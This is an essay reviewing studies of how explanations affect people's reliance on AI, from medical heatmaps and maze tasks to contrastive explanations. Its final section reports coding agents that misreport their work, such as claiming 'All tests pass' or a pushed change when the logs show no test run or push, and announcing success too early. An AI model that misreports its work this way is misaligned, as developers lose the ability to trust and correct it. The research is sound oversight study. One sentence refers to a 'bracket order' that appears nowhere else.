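Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence for other kinds of explanation in medical imaging is also thin.

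### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Some explanations do help people catch an AI's mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's output against what they stand to gain from it. On this view, overreliance (accepting a wrong AI output) is partly a choice, and explanations reduce it only if they make checking sufficiently easier.

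They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using a task unrelated to medicine. Participants looked at a maze with four possible exits and had to say which exit could be reached from the start. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments, suggested an exit. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

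The highlighted path made no measurable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Other participants got the same path as a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation, presumably because following the list through the maze was too much work. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

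People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, they could give up part of their pay for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path than for the written explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues set out their account in words. In its simplest form it comes to an inequality, and an explanation should turn blind acceptance into checking when

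cost of checking < chance of an error × cost of an error < cost of doing the task alone

The first half means that checking is worth the effort, and the second means that the person wouldn't have bothered with the task without the explanation.

Suppose a task takes nine minutes to do alone, the AI gets it wrong one time in five, and a wrong answer takes 20 minutes to fix. Accepting every answer takes 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes on average, which is less than nine, so without an explanation a busy person accepts. If the AI gives an explanation that takes one minute to check, checking is faster than accepting. Even if the person has to do the whole task whenever the check finds an error, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 minutes. If the explanation takes six minutes to check, the person still accepts every answer, because accepting takes only four minutes on average.

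If the task took only two minutes, the person would do it anyway and an explanation would help little, as in the small mazes. If a wrong answer took an hour to fix, accepting the AI's answer would lead to an average of 12 minutes of corrections, so the person would do the task alone even without an explanation. The larger bonus in the maze experiment also pushed people toward doing the task themselves.

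The inequality assumes that a check always exposes an error. That is true in a maze, because a path through a wall can't be right, but a heatmap proves very little about the diagnosis, even though it is quick to look at. If a ten-second glance exposed only one error in 50, it would save about five seconds (0.02 × 4 minutes) and wouldn't be worth taking. The JAMA result therefore fits the account, although the experiment didn't measure how long clinicians looked at the heatmaps or how they interpreted them.

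Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that highlights in image recognition, unlike the paths in their study, give incomplete information about how a model works. They also caution that their explanations were perfect, which real ones are not. Their participants were online workers with little at stake. A doctor with a real patient has much more to lose from an error, which should encourage checking, but also has less time.

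### Advice against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested the effect of time pressure. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and a set of rules for choosing the medicine, so the task was a logic puzzle that needed no medical knowledge. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its choice, which participants could check against the rules.

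In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with on-screen timers showing a recommended one minute per alien and others without. Among those who saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle, overreliance, which included accepting the inferior medicine, was 41% without timers and 59% with them. Among those who had to answer before seeing the advice, it was 36% without timers and 44% with them.

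Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first took 41 seconds per alien and scored 0.74 out of 1 for accuracy, while people who answered first took 55 seconds and scored 0.76. Following an AI that is usually right saves time and often gives the right answer, so showing the advice first looks better on average, but every mistake counts equally in an average. In an emergency room, accepting a few of the AI's errors could matter more than saving 14 seconds on every patient. The same is true for someone who has five minutes to approve an agent's work.

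An earlier experiment with 159 people, who alternated between working with and without timers, found no significant rise in overreliance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with a timer kept working in much the same way after it was removed. If clinicians do the same, they might not become more careful during a quiet shift. People who overrelied in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they benefited most from seeing the advice late. On hard puzzles under time pressure, seeing it late raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%.

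### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had already tested asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, along with two other methods. They call all three cognitive forcing functions, a term from research on medical errors for anything that interrupts a snap judgement and makes a person think. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that had less but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and suggested replacements, estimating how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour would be.

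Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or commit to an answer before seeing them. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, those who had seen its advice right away agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the others.

The forcing methods undid a little under half of the harm done by the AI's wrong advice. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its advice immediately and 27% for those the researchers made to think.

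Across all questions, forcing people to think did not change how many they answered correctly, because most of the advice was good. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse on questions where the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the more dangerous one.

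The benefits also depended on how much people enjoyed mental effort, which psychologists measure with a short questionnaire. People became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong whether or not they enjoyed mental effort, but only those who did became significantly better at getting the whole swap right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing methods work by making it harder to accept an answer blindly. A highlighted path instead makes the answer easier to check. Making answers easier to check seems preferable where it's possible, since nobody has to wait 30 seconds for good advice, but it needs a task in which a short look can reveal an error.

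### What 106 experiments found

In most research on explanations up to 2023, as in these studies, a model produced one answer and a person made the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

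People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse, by 0.23, than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less emphasis on explanations and more on dividing work between people and AI.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone. In one of the pooled studies, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people alone managed 55%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task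 also know better when to trust the AI, which would help explain why an explanation alone achieves so little.

A September 2026 reanalysis of the same studies makes the result look less final. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined whether participants found out if their answers were right. At least one group got this feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. When they had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by an estimated 0.30, although the margin of error included no benefit.

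It makes sense that people need to see some explanations turn out wrong before they can recognise a bad one. Participants in the maze experiments learned immediately in practice rounds whether each answer was correct. But none of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed compared groups with and without feedback in the same experiment, so something else about those few studies could explain the difference. Feedback is also harder to provide in a hospital than in a maze experiment, because the right diagnosis may not be known for weeks, if ever.

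### Explanations from language models

The newest evidence is more favourable to explanations, but it doesn't show that they protect people when the AI is wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), published in *AutoAnalysis* in October, follows up their earlier work by using AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the results. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI again did better than people working alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. This time, the gain over working alone was larger when the AI explained itself.

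That finding comes from an exploratory comparison between different experiments, and it may have arisen because the explanations made people follow the AI more readily. If an AI is usually right, following it more readily will raise people's scores, even if they barely read the explanation. They would also follow it more readily when it was wrong.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) is consistent with this worry. The researchers built an assistant that searches clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them to support its answers. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

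The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a much bigger gain than the accurate model had produced in the JAMA study, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. After seeing the assistant's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their own incorrect answers and changed 23 correct ones to incorrect ones. When they disagreed with the assistant, their response depended heavily on how they judged the citations.

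| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the assistant | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Assistant wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had reason to give weight to the citations. When most of those who rated a question found a supporting passage, the assistant was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not. But a passage can agree with an answer that is wrong for the patient. Physicians can quickly confirm that the assistant has a source by reading the passage, but it takes more work to check whether the source applies to the patient, and they have to do that themselves.

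The bottom row of the table contains only 48 decisions. The physicians judged which citations were supportive, and someone already inclined to believe an answer may read its sources more generously. No group saw the answers without citations, so the study can't show how many of the mistakes the citations caused. The study does show that answering first offers limited protection, since all these physicians had done so and 15 of the 23 in the lower left cell still gave up a correct answer.

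The assistant in this part of the study ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but doctors might not catch a larger share of them, since errors could be harder to spot when a model cites well and is nearly always right.

If clinicians can't reliably recognise a bad prediction, software could try to withhold it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same kind of breathing cases. When the model was wrong, seeing its predictions lowered the accuracy of clinicians' treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of the wrong predictions, which recovered part of the loss.

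The test was generous, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and a hospital wouldn't have these. Even so, when clinicians saw the message, they more often failed to treat a disease that the patient had, which in these cases may be more harmful than treating one the patient doesn't have. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong, although all of them had ticked a box beforehand to confirm that a hidden prediction could have been positive or negative.

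## Explaining why one option was chosen over the one a person expected

In the breathing experiment, a clinician who suspected heart failure would have wanted to know what counted against that diagnosis, but the heatmaps didn't show this. To explain it, a system has to identify the alternative the person has in mind, which people rarely state. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that predicts the alternative and explains only how it differs from the AI's choice.

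Their participants read a short description of a fictional person and chose the best of seven exercises for them. The researchers wanted a task that resembled choosing a medical treatment, with goals, physical limits and preferences to weigh, but that anyone could attempt. The method has four steps:

1. An AI model picks an exercise.
2. A second model, trained on laypeople's answers, predicts which exercise a person would pick. If that is also the AI's choice, the method takes the next most likely one.
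3. The method compares the two exercises and works out where each is better.
4. A language model (GPT-4) turns the differences into a short text, adding everyday facts the reader may need, such as that cardio helps with weight loss.

The comparison in the third step is simple arithmetic. Each exercise has a score

*w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

where each *g* measures how well the exercise suits the person in one respect, such as intensity or flexibility, and each *w* is the weight an expert in human movement gives it. The second model uses the same formula, with weights learned from 100 choices by 20 laypeople. To explain a choice, the method takes the expert's weights and subtracts one exercise's points from the other's, line by line.

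Natalie, one of the fictional people, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes exercising indoors and in groups. The AI picked pilates, while the second model predicted that people would pick resistance training. The points below are invented, but they produce the same contrast as the study.

| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
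|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In a group | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A positive difference is a reason for pilates, and a negative one is a point to concede. The method leaves out anything with a difference of zero.

The usual kind of explanation gives only the reasons for the AI's choice. Shortened, the one for Natalie comes to this:

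> The AI suggests pilates because it is gentle enough for Natalie's fitness level, builds muscle and flexibility, and is something she can do indoors with other people.

The contrastive one comes to this:

Many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, but the AI suggests pilates because she wants both muscle and flexibility. Resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does much more for her flexibility.

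Most of the first text is equally true of resistance training, so a reader who expected that exercise still can't see why it wasn't chosen. The second text can skip intensity, setting and company because the two exercises don't differ in those respects. It also says that pilates is worse for building muscle, which the first text leaves out. In the study, the full versions of the two texts were about the same length. The second covered fewer topics and used the space to explain the one difference that decided the choice.

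### Accuracy with the AI and skill without it

The analysis covered 628 American adults recruited online. Each chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 with one of five kinds of help, then for five more without help. The researchers set the simulated AI to be right for ten of the 14.

With the AI's help, people who saw the predicted contrast chose correctly 56% of the time, about the same as the 58% for people who saw only the reasons for the AI's choice. People without AI chose correctly 31% of the time. The two AI groups differed afterwards, when everyone worked alone again. The percentages in the table adjust for how well people did at the start.

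| Help during the middle 14 choices | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 43% | 59% |

The gain of 8 percentage points over the usual explanation was statistically significant, but on five questions it amounts to less than half a question. The researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the gain lasts. They also removed people who scored below 20% with the AI's help, but didn't apply this rule to the group without AI. This probably makes all four AI groups look better than they should compared with that group, though not compared with one another.

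People learned more about exercise from the contrast, but they were no better at catching the AI's mistakes. On the four questions where the AI was wrong, people with any kind of AI help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. Those who saw a contrast before answering felt freer in their choices than those who saw only the AI's reasons, but they followed wrong advice about as often.

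### Where "why not" did worse

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation, then tested how well they understood the system. People understood the system better and trusted it more when told why it had behaved as it did. Explanations of why it had *not* behaved in some other way led to poorer understanding, although people still performed adequately.

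The two results are compatible because Lim and colleagues tested how well people understood the system, while Buçinca and colleagues tested how well people could choose exercises. Someone who reads the contrast about Natalie learns that pilates is good for flexibility, but not that the model also scores intensity, so they may be surprised if the model later rejects boxing for a frail man. The longer list of reasons would have prepared them. An auditor who needs to predict a system's behaviour may therefore be better off with an explanation of why it made a decision, while a person who disagrees with one decision may be better off with an explanation of why the system chose that option over the one they expected.

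Explaining only why the expected option was rejected also gives just half of the comparison. The contrast about Natalie covers what each exercise is better at, which a list of reasons for rejecting resistance training would not.

### Guessing what the person expected

The contrast helps only if it names the option the person expected, which the second model could predict only roughly. It correctly predicted which of two exercises a layperson would favour 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was also better at the task than the laypeople it was meant to imitate. On new characters, its first choice matched the expert model's 60% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for laypeople. Pooling many people's answers cancels out the individual mistakes that the explanation is supposed to address.

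A simpler method is to use the AI's second choice as the alternative. Buçinca and colleagues found that this would have produced the same alternative as their model 63% of the time. They didn't test this method on any group, so the experiment can't show that predicting people's choices is worth the extra work. Even a random exercise did only 6 points worse than the predicted one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers point out that any exercise on the list would have suited the fictional person somewhat, whereas a random medical treatment would usually be absurd.

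If people give their own answer first, the AI doesn't have to predict it. In the experiment, people learned no more this way than when the AI predicted their answer, and they felt less competent and less free when the AI criticised the choice they had just made. The researchers propose training a model on each person's past decisions instead. In medicine, they suggest using the treatment recommended by official guidelines as the expected answer, since a doctor is likely to have it in mind.

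When a person asks only "why?", the system has to infer which alternative they have in mind. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he supposedly said that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people work out which alternative a question refers to. Groups of about 50 people read the same 15 short scenes. One group said what the questioner meant, and the others said what they expected to happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead.

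The last of these predicted people's interpretations best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for prior expectation. In one scene, Frank wants cooler air, and an air conditioner would work better than a window. A reader might at first expect Frank to act, but once Sally has opened the window, the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. So a system that explains its choice by predicting what people expected beforehand, as the exercise method does, could compare it with the wrong alternative.

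The language model GPT-5.2's most frequent interpretation matched people's in 10 of the same 15 scenes, while that of Llama-3.1-70B, a much older model, matched in 12. Newer models may do better, but the scenes made the task easier than it is in real life by offering only three possible meanings. The questioners were also fictional, so the experiment shows which meaning people agree on, which may not be what a real questioner intended.

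If a system can't tell which alternative matters, it could cover them all. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works out how to do this for software agents that programmers build from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts:

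- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop.

If the person asks why the agent didn't fetch a colleague's card, the explanation needs only its second and fifth parts. If they don't name an alternative, Winikoff's rule keeps every part that would help answer the question for at least one possible alternative. Going to the shop was one such alternative, and explaining why the agent didn't do that takes all six parts, so the person gets the long answer that the contrast was meant to avoid.

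Long answers may also have drawbacks. Winikoff's experiment with people provided some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers and trusted the system more after reading them. In some situations, though, a full explanation did worse than no explanation.

### A true comparison with the wrong alternative

Suppose the AI had wrongly suggested resistance training for Natalie:

> Many people would choose aerobics for Natalie. The AI suggests resistance training, because it builds more muscle.

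The comparison is true, and resistance training may well be better than aerobics, but it leaves out Pilates, the right answer. The experiment produced its wrong advice in much the same way. On the four questions where the AI had to be wrong, the researchers replaced its choice with the wrong answer laypeople were most likely to give and compared it with their next most likely wrong answer, so participants saw two wrong answers and a sound argument for the better one.

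The explanations on those questions were also unfaithful, because the suggestion came from the model of laypeople's choices but the reasons came from the expert's weights, and readers could not have known this from the text.

Buçinca and colleagues think this set-up may explain why the contrast didn't reduce overreliance, since earlier studies had found that a second suggestion sometimes helps. They recommend testing cases where the alternative is better than the AI's choice. When participants rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to choose the named alternative than people who hadn't seen it, and a random alternative attracted them about as much as a predicted one. Naming an alternative might therefore help some people avoid following bad advice, but it could also lead them to another mistake if the alternative is poor.

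The researchers also suggest showing contrasts only when the AI is confident, which helps only if its confidence is justified. Another safeguard would be to name two alternatives, the one the person probably expected and the AI's second choice. In about six cases out of ten, these would be the same exercise, so the explanation would be no longer than before. Neither safeguard works if the AI ranks the right answer near the bottom.

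### Evidence for and against every option

Tim Miller, who helped bring contrastive explanation into AI research, later criticised how designers use it. Miller (2023) calls this use persuasion in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, because the system gives evidence for its own recommendation and against the alternatives. He compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and then gives you the reasons for and against it. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Bluster.

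Miller proposes building systems like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three likely conditions out of seven without ranking them, and the doctor decides which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool might list the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then look at melanoma in the same way. This avoids having to guess which alternative the doctor has in mind, but it gives the doctor more to read. Miller intends it for important, infrequent decisions by people who have time, and he acknowledges that they may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations.

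The first controlled test was favourable. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, while another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The second group's answers matched the model's wrong predictions 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the first group, and the second group took no longer. Its answers also differed from the model's correct predictions more often, 24% of the time compared with 18%.

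Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model is right. If these rates stayed the same, showing the evidence without a prediction would prevent about 21 agreements with the model in every 100 cases where it was wrong, and cause about 7 extra errors in every 100 where it was right. These effects balance when the model is right about 76% of the time, and above that, showing the prediction would work better on average. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong prediction can still pick another wrong price.

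Leaving out the recommendation also doesn't remove the model's influence. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. In a follow-up where people explained their answers, every participant who saw evidence for all three prices chose medium. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and don't yet have a solution.

A second test found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people in Germany estimated the likelihood that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against did no better than people with a plain recommendation or no AI at all, and they took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for either of the other groups. Only 57 of the 91 people who could open the evidence did so every time, which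 suggests that this kind of help is easier to prefer in principle than to use. However, the model wasn't much better at the task than the participants, who had only two options and no special expertise, so this wasn't the kind of decision Miller had in mind.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy might miss. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between five designs, including one without AI, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion from signal detection theory:

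*c* = −½ [*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false alarm rate)]

A hit is finding a theme that is there, and a false alarm is finding one that isn't. *Z* converts the rate of each into standard deviations on a normal curve. People who say yes more readily have more hits and more false alarms, which lowers *c*. In all three designs with a recommendation, *c* fell. It didn't change significantly when people explored the evidence without a recommendation, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 when given a plain recommendation.

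Two groups can thus be equally accurate but make different mistakes. If the question were whether a suspect's files matched a crime, the group with recommendations would accuse more innocent people and miss fewer guilty ones. An investigator might be willing to spend 20 more seconds to avoid the extra false accusations. But the people who explored the evidence were no more accurate than those without AI, so the experiment doesn't show that the evidence helped them decide.

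All three experiments used members of the public, while Miller designed his approach for experts. The approach is also still in development. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building it on computational argumentation, a formal way of representing claims and the arguments for and against them, so that several models could debate the options and people could challenge individual arguments.

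## What coding agents report, what their logs show and what developers read

With exercises and house prices, people could reject the AI's answer before anything happened, but a coding agent hands over finished work. A developer asks it to fix a bug or add a feature, and it reads files, edits them and runs commands, often for dozens of steps, before sending a final message reporting the result. A busy developer may read little else.

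*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such reports with the log of the same work and with the plan, in which the agent had said what it would do. The agent writes both the plan and the report, so only the log gives an independent check on them.

The sessions came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding work. Open-source developers join by installing a tool that records their sessions with coding agents and links them to the resulting code changes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code in 83% of the sessions.

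### Comparing a plan, a log and a report

Text and actions aren't directly comparable, so the researchers sorted both into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing tasks or other agents, and everything else. A language model picked out the steps in each plan and the claims in each report. Each record then became a sequence of these types.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. Instead, it reads two files, changes one, reads and changes a third, and fetches a web page. It then reports that it changed the code and ran the tests.

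```
plan    P = read, write, execute
log     L = read, read, write, read, write, network
report  R = write, execute
```

Divergence measures how much of the plan is missing from the log. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here the plan and the log share "read, write", which is two of the plan's three steps:

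divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*| = 1 − 2/3 = 0.33

Omission is the share of log entries that no claim in the report refers to. Suppose the claim about changing the code matches one of the edits and the claim about the tests matches nothing:

omission = 1 − (matched log entries) / |*L*| = 1 − 1/6 = 0.83

Recoverability is meant to capture how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model sees only the report and lists the actions it implies. The list gets an F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that are right with the share of real actions that made the list. If the model lists one write and one execute, only the write is right:

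recoverability = 2 × (correctly listed actions) / (listed actions + |*L*|) = 2 × 1 / (2 + 6) = 0.25

Repair compares how well the report fits the plan with how well it fits the log:

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*| = 2/2 − 1/2 = +0.5

A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to the work. In the example, the agent reports the tests it had meant to run.

### Short reports and abandoned plans

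Average omission in the real sessions was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Average recoverability was 0.20. Both numbers mostly measure how short the reports are, so they are less alarming than they sound.

A typical report contained four claims, and a typical session had 59 actions. Each claim can match at most one action, so a report of that length omits at least 55 of the 59 actions, or 93%, even if every claim is true and well chosen. The median omission rate was 94.9%, close to that minimum. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that length partly explains the scale of omission.

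Recoverability has a similar limit. A reader who lists four of 59 actions, all correctly, gets an F1 score of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the median of 0.14. The reader was also a model told not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A developer would assume that an agent read a file before editing it, and so could recover more actions.

Because the omission score counts every unmentioned action equally, an agent could lower its score by listing every file it opened, which would make the report longer but no more useful. In the bracket order, the buyer needed to know about the assembly date, and a fuller list of catalogue searches wouldn't have told them about it.

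Divergence and repair cover only the sessions where the agent stated a plan. Divergence averaged 0.36 across 2,646 sessions. It had no relation to whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and there is no reason to expect one, since an agent that learns something halfway through should depart from its plan. It is also hard to establish what the plan was, because some agents wrote both a task list and a plan in prose, and the two agreed only weakly.

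Repair averaged about 0.1 and its median was zero, so reports didn't generally look more like the plan than the log. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log better than the plan when agents followed their plans, and the reverse when agents abandoned most of a plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back toward the plan as execution departs from it.

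Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, then every sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and repair can't be above zero. More generally,

repair ≤ divergence × |*P*| / |*R*|

In the example, the limit is 0.33 × 3/2 = 0.5, which equals the score. The highest possible score therefore rises with divergence, whatever the agent writes. The researchers found that the lengths of the three records explained almost none of the relationship, but adjusting for length doesn't remove this limit. There may also be a real tendency, because repair could have stayed negative at high divergence and didn't. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the rise is due to arithmetic.

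### "All tests pass"

Individual claims are more informative than the averages, so the table gives five that a person checked against the log. In these logs, a commit saves a set of changes, a push sends them to the shared copy of the project, and a pull request (PR) is a request for colleagues to accept them.

| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | File reads and text searches through the test files, but no test run | No |
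| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Reads, three edits and two commands that display the state of the project, but no push | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands inspecting an automated build, then more reads, but nothing that creates a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts a review comment | Yes |

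The first claim is short and clear, and it tells developers what they want to know. They will take it as the result of a test run, but the agent didn't run the tests. The claim may still be true, since the tests might have passed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this pattern repeatedly among the unsupported claims. They also found precise counts that nobody could verify, such as 39 modified files in a session whose log has only a handful of edits. Almost a third of all claims stated an outcome rather than an action.

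This matters more than the omission score because a developer can ask about something the report leaves out, but has no reason to ask about tests that appear to have passed.

The study can't establish how common such claims are, because the step that would have counted them failed its validation. Simple rules matched 45% of the claims to the log by file name or command, and a language model judged most of the rest. A person then judged 99 of the model's cases without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 55. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the person 36%, so they would have agreed on about 45% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

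κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

Zero means chance agreement and one means perfect agreement. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the person rejected. The model's overall estimate that 35% of claims lacked support is therefore probably too low, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it. The person rejected 63 of the 99 claims, but that rate can't be applied to all reports either, because the sample came only from claims that the simple rules couldn't classify.

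Other evidence suggests that false reports are a regular problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer visibly corrected or objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118 such moments, and in 23% of them (about 3,600) the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. A language model did the searching and labelling here too, but its results did much better in human checks, with two experts confirming 93% of a sample of 200 cases as genuine. The evidence isn't fully independent of SWE-chat, which supplied 28% of the sessions.

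Over the 15 months to April 2026, developers objected less often, but misreporting made up a growing share of their objections. The increase wasn't statistically significant in either code editors or command-line tools alone. Some of it could reflect the growing number of command-line sessions in the data, since misreporting is more common in those sessions.

Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that a developer noticed and complained about, so their figures leave out any developer who believed a false "All tests pass" and moved on.

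### What developers read

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent called Cline to write a script that found a particular Excel file in a folder and copied data from it. The engineers had no time limit.

All four concentrated during the planning. Three checked the files in the folder before starting, and three carefully reread the plan and the conversation. When Cline began writing and running code, two looked around the room until it had something for them, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. At the end they looked at the finished Excel file but did not change the code. In a survey straight afterwards, nobody correctly answered how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

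Forgetting the number of functions matters little if the spreadsheet is correct. Checking the spreadsheet also helped one engineer notice an inconsistency and give Cline clearer instructions until it was fixed. Like the people in the maze experiments, the engineers used the check that took the least effort. But one correct spreadsheet doesn't show what the script will do with an unusual file, and only two engineers could analyse the code well enough to judge that. With only four people and one small task, the study can't show how common any of this is.

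For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was working. After it finished, they relied on four shortcuts, which look different when compared with the logs.

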